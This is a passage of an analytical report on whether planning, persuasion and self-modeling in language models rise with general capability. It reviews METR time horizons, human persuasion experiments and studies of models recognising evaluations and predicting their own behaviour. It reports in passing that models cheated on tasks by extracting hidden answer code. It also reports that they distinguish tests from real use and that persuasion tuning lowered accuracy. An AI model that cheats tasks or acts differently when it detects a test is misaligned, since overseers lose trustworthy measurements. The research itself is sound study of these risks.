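The analysis predicted a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR couldn't test this prediction because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite it was using. According to METR (2026), the longest task in that suite takes people about 30 hours, and only 31 of the 228 tasks take 8 hours or more.

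METR could still measure the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. The prediction was 5.5 hours, and METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a follow-up, lowered the prediction to 4.6 hours after Anthropic recalculated the index, apparently with 11 evaluations instead of 25. It also notes that METR tested an early version of the model, while the prediction was for the launch version. Testing both versions would have come close to the before-and-after comparison we need.

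Horizon estimates for frontier models have other problems. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In a separate note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that correcting errors in the recorded task lengths could cut frontier horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range of 0% to 60%.

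METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one new task, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such work includes deciding which goals are worth pursuing, whereas formal planning problems specify the goal in advance.

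Naam argues more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolating time horizons from ECI scores greatly overestimates what models can do on real research tasks inside OpenAI. Those tasks are messier than METR's, so unclear goals and missing context may explain more of the gap than weak planning does. Either way, a high general score predicts performance on long projects less reliably than the close fit on software tasks suggests.

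### The missing comparison

Across models, performance on both formal planning and long software tasks rises strongly with general capability. Planning's loading on the general factor is still unknown, because none of the factor analyses discussed earlier included a substantial set of formal planning tasks. The closest evidence is Zhu's finding that a model's average score on other benchmarks predicts its score on multi-step economic tasks fairly well.

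Time horizons also can't show how elicitation affects a single model, because METR normally publishes one result per model after trying out scaffolds on a small set of tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that most models used the same scaffold.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 would make a good test, since they share a pretrained base and differ mainly in post-training. Researchers could run both on the 360 standard and renamed planning tasks and a dozen general benchmarks, then check whether planning gained more or less than its loading predicts. With 360 tasks, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the test could detect gains of 8 points or more.

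## Whether persuasion rises with general capability

A program can check whether a plan works, but persuasion has no correct answer to check against, so researchers have to measure an argument's effect on an audience. The audience may be people who report their opinions, people who make a real decision, or other language models.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model. Researchers randomly assign some participants to a control conversation on a neutral topic. If average agreement afterwards is 59 among people the model tried to persuade and 50 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 9 percentage points.

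Other experiments measure decisions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask UK adults to sign real petitions. In their second experiment, a persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight persuasion strategies they compared, giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures.

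Effects on attitudes and on signing correlated at only 0.18 across the eight strategies, and at 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment. With only 15 combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55. But attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did.

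Automated tests replace the human audience with a language model, or have a model judge the arguments. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluator* ran nine such tests on the same fifteen models. Eight gave reliable scores, but the mean rank correlation among them was only 0.25, far below the median correlation of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between ordinary benchmarks.

Refusals account for some of the disagreement. In one game, the model tries to trick another model into saying a secret word. Claude Fable 5.1 scored zero because it refused every round, so its score doesn't measure how well it would have played. Leaving out refused attempts raised the mean correlation to 0.34.

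Persuasion rarely appears in the benchmark sets used for factor analysis, mainly because measuring it well requires many participants. A 2024 experiment on 24 models had 25,982. Results from separate experiments are also hard to combine because their topics, participants and formats differ. For example, a conversation with GPT-4o changed attitudes 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. Automated tests are easier to run, but if analysts used them, persuasion's factor loading would depend heavily on which test they chose.

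### Larger models and better post-training

In the 2024 experiment, reported in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), participants read one short message on a US political issue. Persuasion rose by about 2.9 points with each tenfold increase in a model's parameter count. The paper describes this as sharply diminishing returns, since each further gain of that size takes ten times as many parameters. But the earlier regressions on model size also use the logarithm of parameter count, so this pattern doesn't set persuasion apart from other abilities.

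After the researchers adjusted for task completion, meaning whether a message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side, model size no longer reliably predicted persuasion. The best models already had perfect task completion scores. General capability may therefore help a model write a competent short message but do little more to make it persuasive.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) moved from single messages to conversations. They ran three experiments with 76,977 UK participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Across all base models, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute was associated with a 1.59-point increase in persuasion (interval 1.07 to 2.13).

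Developers post-train their models in different ways, which could hide or exaggerate the effect of scale. The researchers therefore gave a group of open models the same post-training in ordinary conversation. In this group, persuasion rose by 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with only 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85) among models with their developers' own post-training. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, show how much post-training can matter. They are thought to be equal in scale, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, which is more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute.

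The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive on purpose:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** They trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.
- **Reply selection.** The model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a reward model chose the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. This added 2.32 points for open models, about as much as 18 times the compute would at the rate of 1.83 points per tenfold increase. For models with developer post-training, it added only 0.63.
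- **Prompting.** Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points.
- **Personalization.** Using information about the participant added 0.43 points.

Reply selection and prompting are the clearest cases of elicitation, because neither changes the persuading model's parameters. There is no obvious way for reply selection to improve the model's mathematics, because the reward model that selects the replies was trained only to predict changes in political attitudes.

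With reply selection, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg describes this as fine-tuning very small models to match massive ones. That description is a little misleading, because the system still needed a large reward model, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, to choose every reply.

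### The cost in accuracy

The accuracy of the models' claims is another test of whether persuasion improves through general capability. With post-training held constant, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. If post-training and prompting also worked by raising general capability, we would expect them to make models more accurate as well as more persuasive.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
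|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, same post-training | +1.83 points | Higher in larger models |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.5 points |
| Reply selection, open models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | +0.26 | +4.9 |
| Prompt to use facts | +2.29 on average | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |

Only the increase in scale fits the expected pattern. The other changes seem to have worked partly by affecting how many claims the models made. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 with other prompts. A model that makes more claims may have to use facts it is less sure of, so its accuracy can fall even if it knows as much as before.

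The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to fabricate information, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with people who had strong reasons to do well. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows persuasive effects on UK policy issues.

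| Human persuaders | Number | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations.

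A fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people donated to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by 21 pence per person over the control group, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Much of the AI's lead came from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

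This explains the gap between AI and people better than it explains the differences between models, because even a weak model writes faster than a person. It also shows that persuasion can change a lot while a model's parameters stay the same. A strict word limit could lower a mathematics score too, if the model needs to write out its reasoning, so we can't infer from the result whether persuasion and mathematical ability would change together.

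### Persuasion and general capability scores

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* also gave each model a capability score, the average of its standardized results on MMLU-Pro and IFEval. It then correlated that score with results on each persuasion test, following the same approach as Ren and colleagues' study of safety benchmarks.

| Task | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|
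| Change a model's opinion on a social or political claim | 0.90 |
| Justify a choice between two arguments | 0.65 |
| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Make a text more persuasive | 0.58 |
| Trick a model into saying a secret word | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant model into a harmless request | 0.50 |
| Con a model out of money | −0.04 |
| Convince a model of a false fact | −0.57 |

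More capable models mostly did better when the task was honest persuasion. The negative correlation in the last row comes largely from models' unwillingness to argue for false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, corrected the false claim in 64% of its attempts instead of defending it. When it argued for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. That figure may overstate its persuasiveness, because a model that defends only some false claims might choose the more plausible ones.

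These correlations may depend heavily on the weaker models in the sample. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* found a mean correlation between tests of 0.35 among the ten smaller models and 0.00 among the five frontier models. We therefore can't use these tests to determine which frontier model is most persuasive, or whether it is also the most capable. The simulated audience was also a single model, GPT-4.1 mini, and people may respond differently.

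Experiments on people give less support to a close link between general capability and persuasion in frontier models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 participants and concluded that gains in general capability have made models much more persuasive. Their main evidence is that the new models were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, while an earlier study found no significant difference between Claude 3.5 and advertisements. But the new models differ from Claude 3.5 in post-training as well as in general capability.

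The ranking of the models does not fit the conclusion well. Grok models were the least persuasive overall, although the paper cites Grok 4 as scoring about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. On immigration, Grok 4 raised support by 18.8 points, GPT-4.1 by 19.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 22.4. Reasoning gave Grok 4 no obvious advantage over GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, though the two differ in many other ways.

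The prompt to use facts lowered GPT-4.1's average persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points but slightly raised those of the other three models in that experiment. A prompt that makes one model more persuasive may therefore not do the same for another.

Older evidence is too limited to show whether persuasion rises with general capability. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, but it had only three to five results for each group. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were more persuasive, but the audience was a small Llama model.

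Persuasion seems to rise somewhat with general capability, especially among weaker models and in honest argument. Among frontier models, differences in post-training and prompting can affect persuasion more than general capability does. We can't attribute all of those differences to training aimed at persuasion. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o for other reasons, and the comparison doesn't include the two versions' scores in mathematics or programming, so the newer version could have improved at those too.

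### A ceiling on attitude change

There may be a limit to how far people will change their minds, however good the arguments are. Suppose that limit is 15 points, and each equal step in general capability closes a third of the remaining gap. An effect of 6 points would then rise to 9, 11, 12.3 and 13.2 over four steps. The first step adds 3 points and the fourth adds less than 1, so the best models would look almost equally persuasive even if they differed greatly in capability.

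The rating scale can create a similar limit, because someone who already agrees can't raise their rating much. In the comparison with human persuaders, AI's lead was 8.7 points among participants with fairly low initial agreement and 3.7 among those with fairly high agreement. Hackenburg and colleagues say limited room for change may explain part of this difference. Choosing participants who initially disagree would reduce the problem.

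However, a ceiling doesn't explain the 2025 results. Grok-3 had an estimated 12 times as much pretraining compute as the newer GPT-4o, but it moved participants by 9.1 points and GPT-4o moved them by 11.8, so Grok-3 hadn't reached a limit. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and post-training reached 15.9 points, so most of the models tested were well below any limit. A ceiling could matter more as models improve, and it may already apply to short messages, for which the 2024 study estimated a limit of about 12 points.

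### Predicting an ability outside the factor

Factor analyses that leave out persuasion can't estimate its loading, but other evidence can narrow the possibilities. If persuasion correlates at *a* with knowledge, and knowledge correlates at *b* with the general factor, the correlation *r* between persuasion and the general factor must satisfy

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; r \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

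With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.9, *r* could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89. If *a* is only 0.3, the range is −0.15 to 0.69, so the correlation could be positive or negative. A plausible link through knowledge is therefore a poor substitute for measuring persuasion directly.

The five automated tests of honest persuasion correlate with capability at 0.65 on average. If we treat that as a loading, a rise of 0.5 standard deviations in general capability predicts a rise of about 0.33 standard deviations in persuasion. The three manipulation tests (the secret word, the con and the false fact) have an average correlation of about zero, so the same calculation predicts no change. These rough predictions are based on differences between models, and elicitation may not follow the same pattern.

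Testing them would require running the same model at two reasoning settings and measuring both how well it persuades people and how it scores on ordinary benchmarks. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) includes models that can run with reasoning on or off, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B, but these models try to persuade other language models, not people. A study with human participants should also match reply length and waiting time across the two settings. Otherwise, extended reasoning might appear to improve persuasion only because it led the model to write longer replies with more claims.

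## Whether self-modeling rises with general capability

Self-modeling is harder to treat as one ability than planning or persuasion, because researchers score at least five parts of it in different ways:

- knowing that one is a language model, and in what situation
- recognizing a test
- predicting one's own behavior
- judging which of one's own answers are right
- reporting on one's own internal activity

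A model can answer questions about itself correctly without self-knowledge. It may call itself a language model because post-training taught it to, and it may predict its own behavior well because it has learned how AI assistants usually behave. More careful studies therefore compare the model with an outsider that has the same information.

### Knowledge of being a model

Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) in 2024. According to the 2025 survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs*, it has over 13,000 questions in seven categories. One question asks whether the model could more realistically persuade someone by replying thoughtfully or by relying on its charm and beauty.

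Laine and colleagues found that general knowledge scores only partly predicted SAD scores. Chat models outscored their base models on SAD but not on general knowledge, so post-training seems to have acted on a specific factor here. Much of what post-training taught may have been simple. Anyone who knows what a language model is could answer the question about charm and beauty, so a model needs only that knowledge and the habit of applying it to itself.

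*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapted some of these questions for a broader test of 15 abilities in 18 models. Total scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, and larger and more advanced models tended to score higher. But the total also includes planning, causal reasoning and understanding other people, so this trend is weak evidence about self-modeling.

Li and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B as evidence that the total differs from general capability. The two models have nearly the same Chatbot Arena rating but differ by 24.2 in awareness. That figure can't be points on the full test, where the range is only 20.3, so it may be a percentage.

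Two of the 15 scores fell as the total rose, and both concern self-modeling. For self-monitoring, the model lists which of the stated conditions it used to solve a problem. Only problems it solved correctly count, so a stronger model's average includes harder problems, which could explain the fall. For self-image, the model answers the same question ten times, such as what its favorite ice cream flavor is, and the score is the sum of the squares of each answer's share. Seven answers of chocolate and three of vanilla would give 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. No language model has tasted ice cream, so it's unclear why a consistent answer should count as self-knowledge.

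People did much better than the median model on self-awareness, but this comparison also rests on little evidence, because human scores could vary on only one of the four tasks, knowing the limits of one's knowledge. Two of the other tasks did not suit people. On the third, recognizing one's own writing, people scored 100% in a pilot test, so Li and colleagues fixed the human score at that level.

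### Recognizing tests

Researchers can ask a model how likely it is that a transcript comes from an evaluation. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the model's internal activity.

Studies disagree on whether probes for evaluation awareness work better on larger models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 instruction-tuned models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reports that probe performance rises regularly with size. The researchers left out Qwen models because the results for those models looked anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) covers 11 models in three families, including Qwen, and reports no such regularity. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best probe's accuracy either varied irregularly with size or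 declined. The probe results also did not match the models' behavior.

In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which tested 12 models, frontier models distinguished evaluation from deployment well above chance when researchers asked them directly. Four open-source models had an AUC between 0.78 and 0.81, which means that, given one test transcript and one real one, they rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 80% of the time.

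These answers depend heavily on which question is asked. On two sets of transcripts, one of software tasks and one from GDPval, GPT-5.4 gave probabilities of 0.05 or less when asked about the motivation behind the task and above 0.89 when asked about its origin. A study that used only one of these questions could place the same model near the bottom or near the top, depending on which one it used.

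Small and large models may also rely on different clues. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) studied six models from the Gemma, Phi and Llama families. The smaller ones mostly responded to the format of the prompt, while the larger ones often reasoned about the context. Scores could therefore rise with size because larger models use a different method, in which case the test lacks measurement invariance.

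The evidence on post-training is more consistent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) follows OLMo 3 through its training, using the copies its developers released at each stage: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and a reasoning version. Probes could distinguish tests from real use in every model examined, and post-training progressively sharpened the distinction. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, cites work by Heidari and colleagues in which the base model already contained this information and supervised fine-tuning amplified it.

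This looks like elicitation, because the model already had the information before post-training, but it may not have the same cause as the gains post-training produces in other scores.

### Predicting one's own behavior

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. The training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. Models also predicted their own behavior better than other models trained on that behavior did, which suggests that they used information the other models lacked. The effect was weak in GPT-3.5, so it may require some general capability. The training did not consistently improve scores on other SAD tasks.

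*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that these models needed special training to show a strong effect. Its test compares a model's stated judgments about grammar with the probabilities the model gives to sentences. After controlling for how similar two models are, the stated judgments matched the model's own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

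The strongest evidence on scale comes from Blandfort and Pawar's *Strangers to Themselves* (2026). They tested nine models on nine evaluations of behavior such as lying under pressure and misusing tools. Three were frontier models, which they ran both with and without reasoning. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user pushed back. The model then had to predict those rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates.

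| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, with its own past record | 0.19 |
| Another model, with the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
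| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| The average behavior of other models | 0.53 |

Models did no better when the question was about themselves, whatever information they had. They also predicted less harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general, by about 15 percentage points when they had only the description.

The poor results don't mean that there was nothing to predict. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of a model's behavior that other models' behavior doesn't explain as

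$$1 - \left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is 56%. The estimates ranged from about 4% for accuracy on ordinary test questions to 97% for following company policy as an agent, so self-knowledge would have been very useful in some evaluations.

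General capability made little difference to how well models' self-reports matched their behavior. On the four evaluations where a comparison was possible, the correlation between self-reports and behavior was only 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones. The interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible.

Turning on reasoning, an elicitation step within one model, left self-reports largely unchanged in the three frontier models. When the models were given the exact test questions, reasoning improved self-prediction in two of the three, but it also improved predictions about AI agents in general. Reasoning therefore seems to have improved the models' analysis of the questions rather than their self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar used only low reasoning effort, so more reasoning might have a larger effect.

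Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, reached a more positive conclusion. On a set of four tasks, models predicted their own output better than other models predicted it (*p* = 0.021). One task was to predict a word in an answer before writing it. In another, GPT-5.2 predicted how it would decide an ethical dilemma after reasoning, and its prediction was closer to that decision than its immediate answer was.

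The two studies may both be right, since they measure different things. A single answer depends on one computation, and the model may have access to some of it. But as Blandfort and Pawar point out, no single computation shows how often a model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations. In Naphade and colleagues' task, a model writes clues to a secret word and a fresh copy guesses it. The copy has the same word associations, so some of the self-advantage they found may require no introspection.

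### Knowing when an answer is right

Some tests of calibration, like the Brier score, mostly measure accuracy. Li and colleagues ask a model whether it knows how to solve a problem, and give it a point if it says "yes" and gets the problem right, or says "no" and gets it wrong. A model that always says "yes" scores 80% if it gets 80% of the problems right and 20% if it gets 20% right.

The AUC of a model's confidence, which measures how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, avoids this. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *CogBattery*, a study of 54 open-weight models with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters, from 23 families. The models did text versions of 13 tasks from human psychology. In one, they answered two-choice questions and rated their confidence.

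| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.9% | 72.2% |
| Average confidence | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| AUC of confidence | 0.573 | 0.714 |

An AUC of 0.573 is only slightly better than chance, and 47 of the 54 models scored below the human figure. Larger models did better, with AUC rising by 0.123 for each tenfold increase in parameter count (interval 0.060 to 0.187). At that rate, a fourteenfold increase would close the average gap between models and people. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters scored 0.026 below people, though the interval runs from 0.140 below to 0.101 above.

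Hou and colleagues also looked at the probability that a model gave each of the two options, which was more informative than its stated confidence. In the 41 models with enough data, this measure had an AUC of 0.763, compared with 0.569 for stated confidence on the same questions. Better elicitation might bring out this extra information.

In another task, models classified strings from an artificial grammar and placed a low or high wager on each answer. Thirty-seven of the 54 models always placed the same wager. Gemma 3 27B, for example, was right 86.7% of the time but always bet low. When Hou and colleagues labeled the wagers A and B and also tested the models with the labels swapped, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever wager it stood for. Most constant wagers therefore reflect a preference for a label rather than confidence in the answer.

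### Two dimensions in CogBattery

Parallel analysis of the 13 task scores kept two dimensions. The first principal component accounted for 39.23% of the variance and correlated at 0.797 with the logarithm of parameter count. After Hou and colleagues removed the effect of model size from every task, the first component's share fell to 27.00%, but two dimensions remained.

The first component accounts for 39.23% of the variance, so the mean correlation among the 13 tasks can be at most about 0.34, by the formula for the component's minimum share. Ordinary benchmarks correlate much more strongly. The second dimension was weak, with an eigenvalue of 2.22 against a random threshold of 1.82, and it changed considerably depending on which model families were sampled.

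Hou and colleagues then tested whether the usual psychological categories describe the models. They sorted the tasks into working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition, which contained the confidence and wagering tasks. For each task, they predicted a withheld model family's scores from the general component of the other twelve tasks, then added the family's results on other tasks in the same category to the predictors.

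The categories reduced the error by 3.02%, with an interval from −5.85% to 6.01%. Of the 600,600 ways to sort the tasks into groups of the same sizes, 14.62% reduced it at least as much. In simulated data with groups about as distinct as they are in people, the true categories nearly always beat at least 95% of the random groupings, so the test could probably have detected groups that distinct. The test is less informative about metacognition, because that category had only two tasks and the wagers mostly measured label preference.

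The structure that Hou and colleagues found may not hold for current reasoning models. Fifty-one of the 54 models they tested answered without reasoning, and none was a closed frontier model. In a memory task where the model decides whether a letter matches the one two places earlier, only the three reasoning models beat people at telling true matches from near misses.

### Reports on internal states

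A model's report on its own internal activity is hard to check because researchers rarely know what that activity means. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic addresses this problem with concept injection. He adds the activity pattern for a known concept to the model's internal state, then checks whether the model's report reflects that concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, did best, although he describes the ability as limited.

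Smaller models show a similar trend. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested six Llama and Gemma models, and all those with more than a billion parameters detected injected patterns reliably above chance. When comparing the strengths of injected abstract concepts, the three Gemma models scored about 85%, 90% and 95%, from smallest to largest. However, results from three models in one family can't separate the effect of size from that of general capability.

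*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) measures how often a model reports an injection when there is one, minus how often it reports one when there is none, so guessing scores zero. OLMo-3.1-32B scored −11.5 points after supervised fine-tuning and +9.8 after preference training, in which the model learns to favor the better of two answers.

The researchers repeated the preference training themselves with 5,000 examples and reached +14.4 points with one setting, but −0.3 with another. The examples came from OLMo's general preference dataset, so the training was not aimed at detecting injections. This makes it a better candidate for co-elicitation than training on introspection. Testing the same copies on mathematics and programming would show whether those abilities improved too.

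Some apparent introspection is no more accurate than an outsider's judgment. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge their temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. Models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. A model can probably infer the setting from the text, as any reader could. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access to internal states as mixed.

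### Whether the parts form one ability

None of these studies gave all five kinds of test to the same models. Li and colleagues come closest, but their benchmark covers neither self-prediction nor internal states. The published scores of ten models on the four tasks that Naphade and colleagues used do allow a rough check on one part of self-modeling. They give these correlations:

| | Predicting a word | Predicting a decision | Identifying the prompt |
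|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a decision | 0.56 | | |
| Identifying the prompt | 0.32 | 0.01 | |
| Giving and guessing clues | −0.24 | −0.13 | −0.30 |

The mean correlation is 0.04, so a sum of the four standardized scores would account for about 28% of their variance, compared with 25% if the tasks were unrelated. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about −0.11 to 0.88. All ten scored above 90% on the clue task, which left little variance to correlate. Without that task, the mean rises to 0.30, still well below the 0.73 that Epoch AI found for ordinary benchmarks.

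Training results are also evidence against self-modeling being a single ability. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior, and the gains in self-prediction did not transfer broadly to other evaluations. The training also changed the models' behavior, so they partly learned to describe how they used to behave.

### What post-training teaches models to say

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that a model's statements about itself come largely from post-training, when nobody checks them against the model's internal states. Raters can reward a modest or confident self-description without knowing whether it is accurate. If developers train their models on similar self-descriptions, the models will agree with one another about themselves, which is close to what Blandfort and Pawar found.

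Laubrock tested whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it turns that into an answer. He asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not. Post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity by an average of 0.34, on a scale where zero is chance. A judge who started at chance and dropped by that much would rank only about 40% of pairs correctly.

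Post-training instead helped when models judged whether negated statements were true. Several base models answered poorly, even though probes could identify the truth almost perfectly in every model, and post-training corrected their answers. The same kind of training can therefore improve or damage a model's report of information it already has.

In a pilot test with short chat messages, GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Opus's confidence ratings often distinguished AI-written messages from the others, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the prompt, but it answered "AI" far too rarely. A different threshold would fix much of that problem. It wouldn't help GPT-5.4-mini, whose ratings ranked most pairs in the wrong order (AUC 0.20 to 0.34).

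Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on chat messages, while the results of probing its internal activity on the texts changed little. A small dataset can therefore improve or worsen a model's apparent ability to recognize AI writing without much changing what the model represents about the text.

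## Specialized abilities that depart from the general factor

A model departs from the general factor when it is consistently better or worse at something than its general level predicts. Persuasion and self-modeling have too few comparable scores to measure such departures well. Mathematics, computer use and cybersecurity have more, partly because programs can grade the tasks.

### From a residual to a real departure

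A residual (the actual score minus the one that a model's general level predicts) may be luck, since noise makes up part of every benchmark's unique variance. Epoch AI estimates how widely scores on each benchmark scatter around their predictions, which lets us express a residual in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{y - \mu}{2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

Here *y* is the actual score, μ is the score predicted from the model's ECI, and σ<sub>b</sub> is the typical scatter on benchmark *b* when the predicted score is 50%. If σ<sub>b</sub> is 0.12, one standard deviation is 12 points at a predicted score of 50% but about 5 points at a predicted score of 5%.

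A large residual on one benchmark doesn't establish a specialized ability, because a model with scores on all 41 benchmarks in the index would have about two residuals beyond two standard deviations by chance. A real specialty should also appear on other benchmarks of the same ability, and preferably in related models.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning and xAI's Grok 3 both have an ECI of 138.07 in an earlier Epoch AI table, but on OTIS Mock AIME, the set of competition problems, Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% and Grok 3 scored 56%. The nine models within one point of that ECI averaged 53%, which is a rough prediction for a model with that ECI.

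| Model | ECI | Score | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 138.6 | 73% | +20 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 138.6 | 64% | +11 |
| Grok-3 mini (low) | 137.5 | 62% | +9 |
| Grok 3 | 138.1 | 56% | +3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 138.0 | 53% | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (16K thinking) | 138.3 | 47% | −6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 138.4 | 42% | −11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 138.6 | 40% | −13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 138.1 | 36% | −17 |

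The nine scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points, so Sonnet 4.5's residual is less than one and a half standard deviations and would mean little by itself. But Claude models fill the bottom four places, which would have a 1 in 126 chance of happening if the order were random. Because these models are closely related, the pattern is weaker evidence than those odds would normally provide.

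Sonnet 4.5's weakness on the competition problems does not appear on FrontierMath, where it scored 5%, the same as the average for models near its ECI. But a weakness of this size would be hard to detect there. Its score on the competition problems is typical of models about 2 ECI points lower, and when FrontierMath scores are this close to zero, that gap corresponds to a difference of less than 2 percentage points.

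Much of the deficit probably comes from the reasoning setting. Three of the four Claude models answered without extended reasoning, while most of the other five are reasoning models. With extended reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 does as well on the competition problems as GPT-5 mini, which has nearly the same ECI. One elicitation step therefore seems to have both raised the model's general score and removed a specific weakness.

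### Epoch AI's second component

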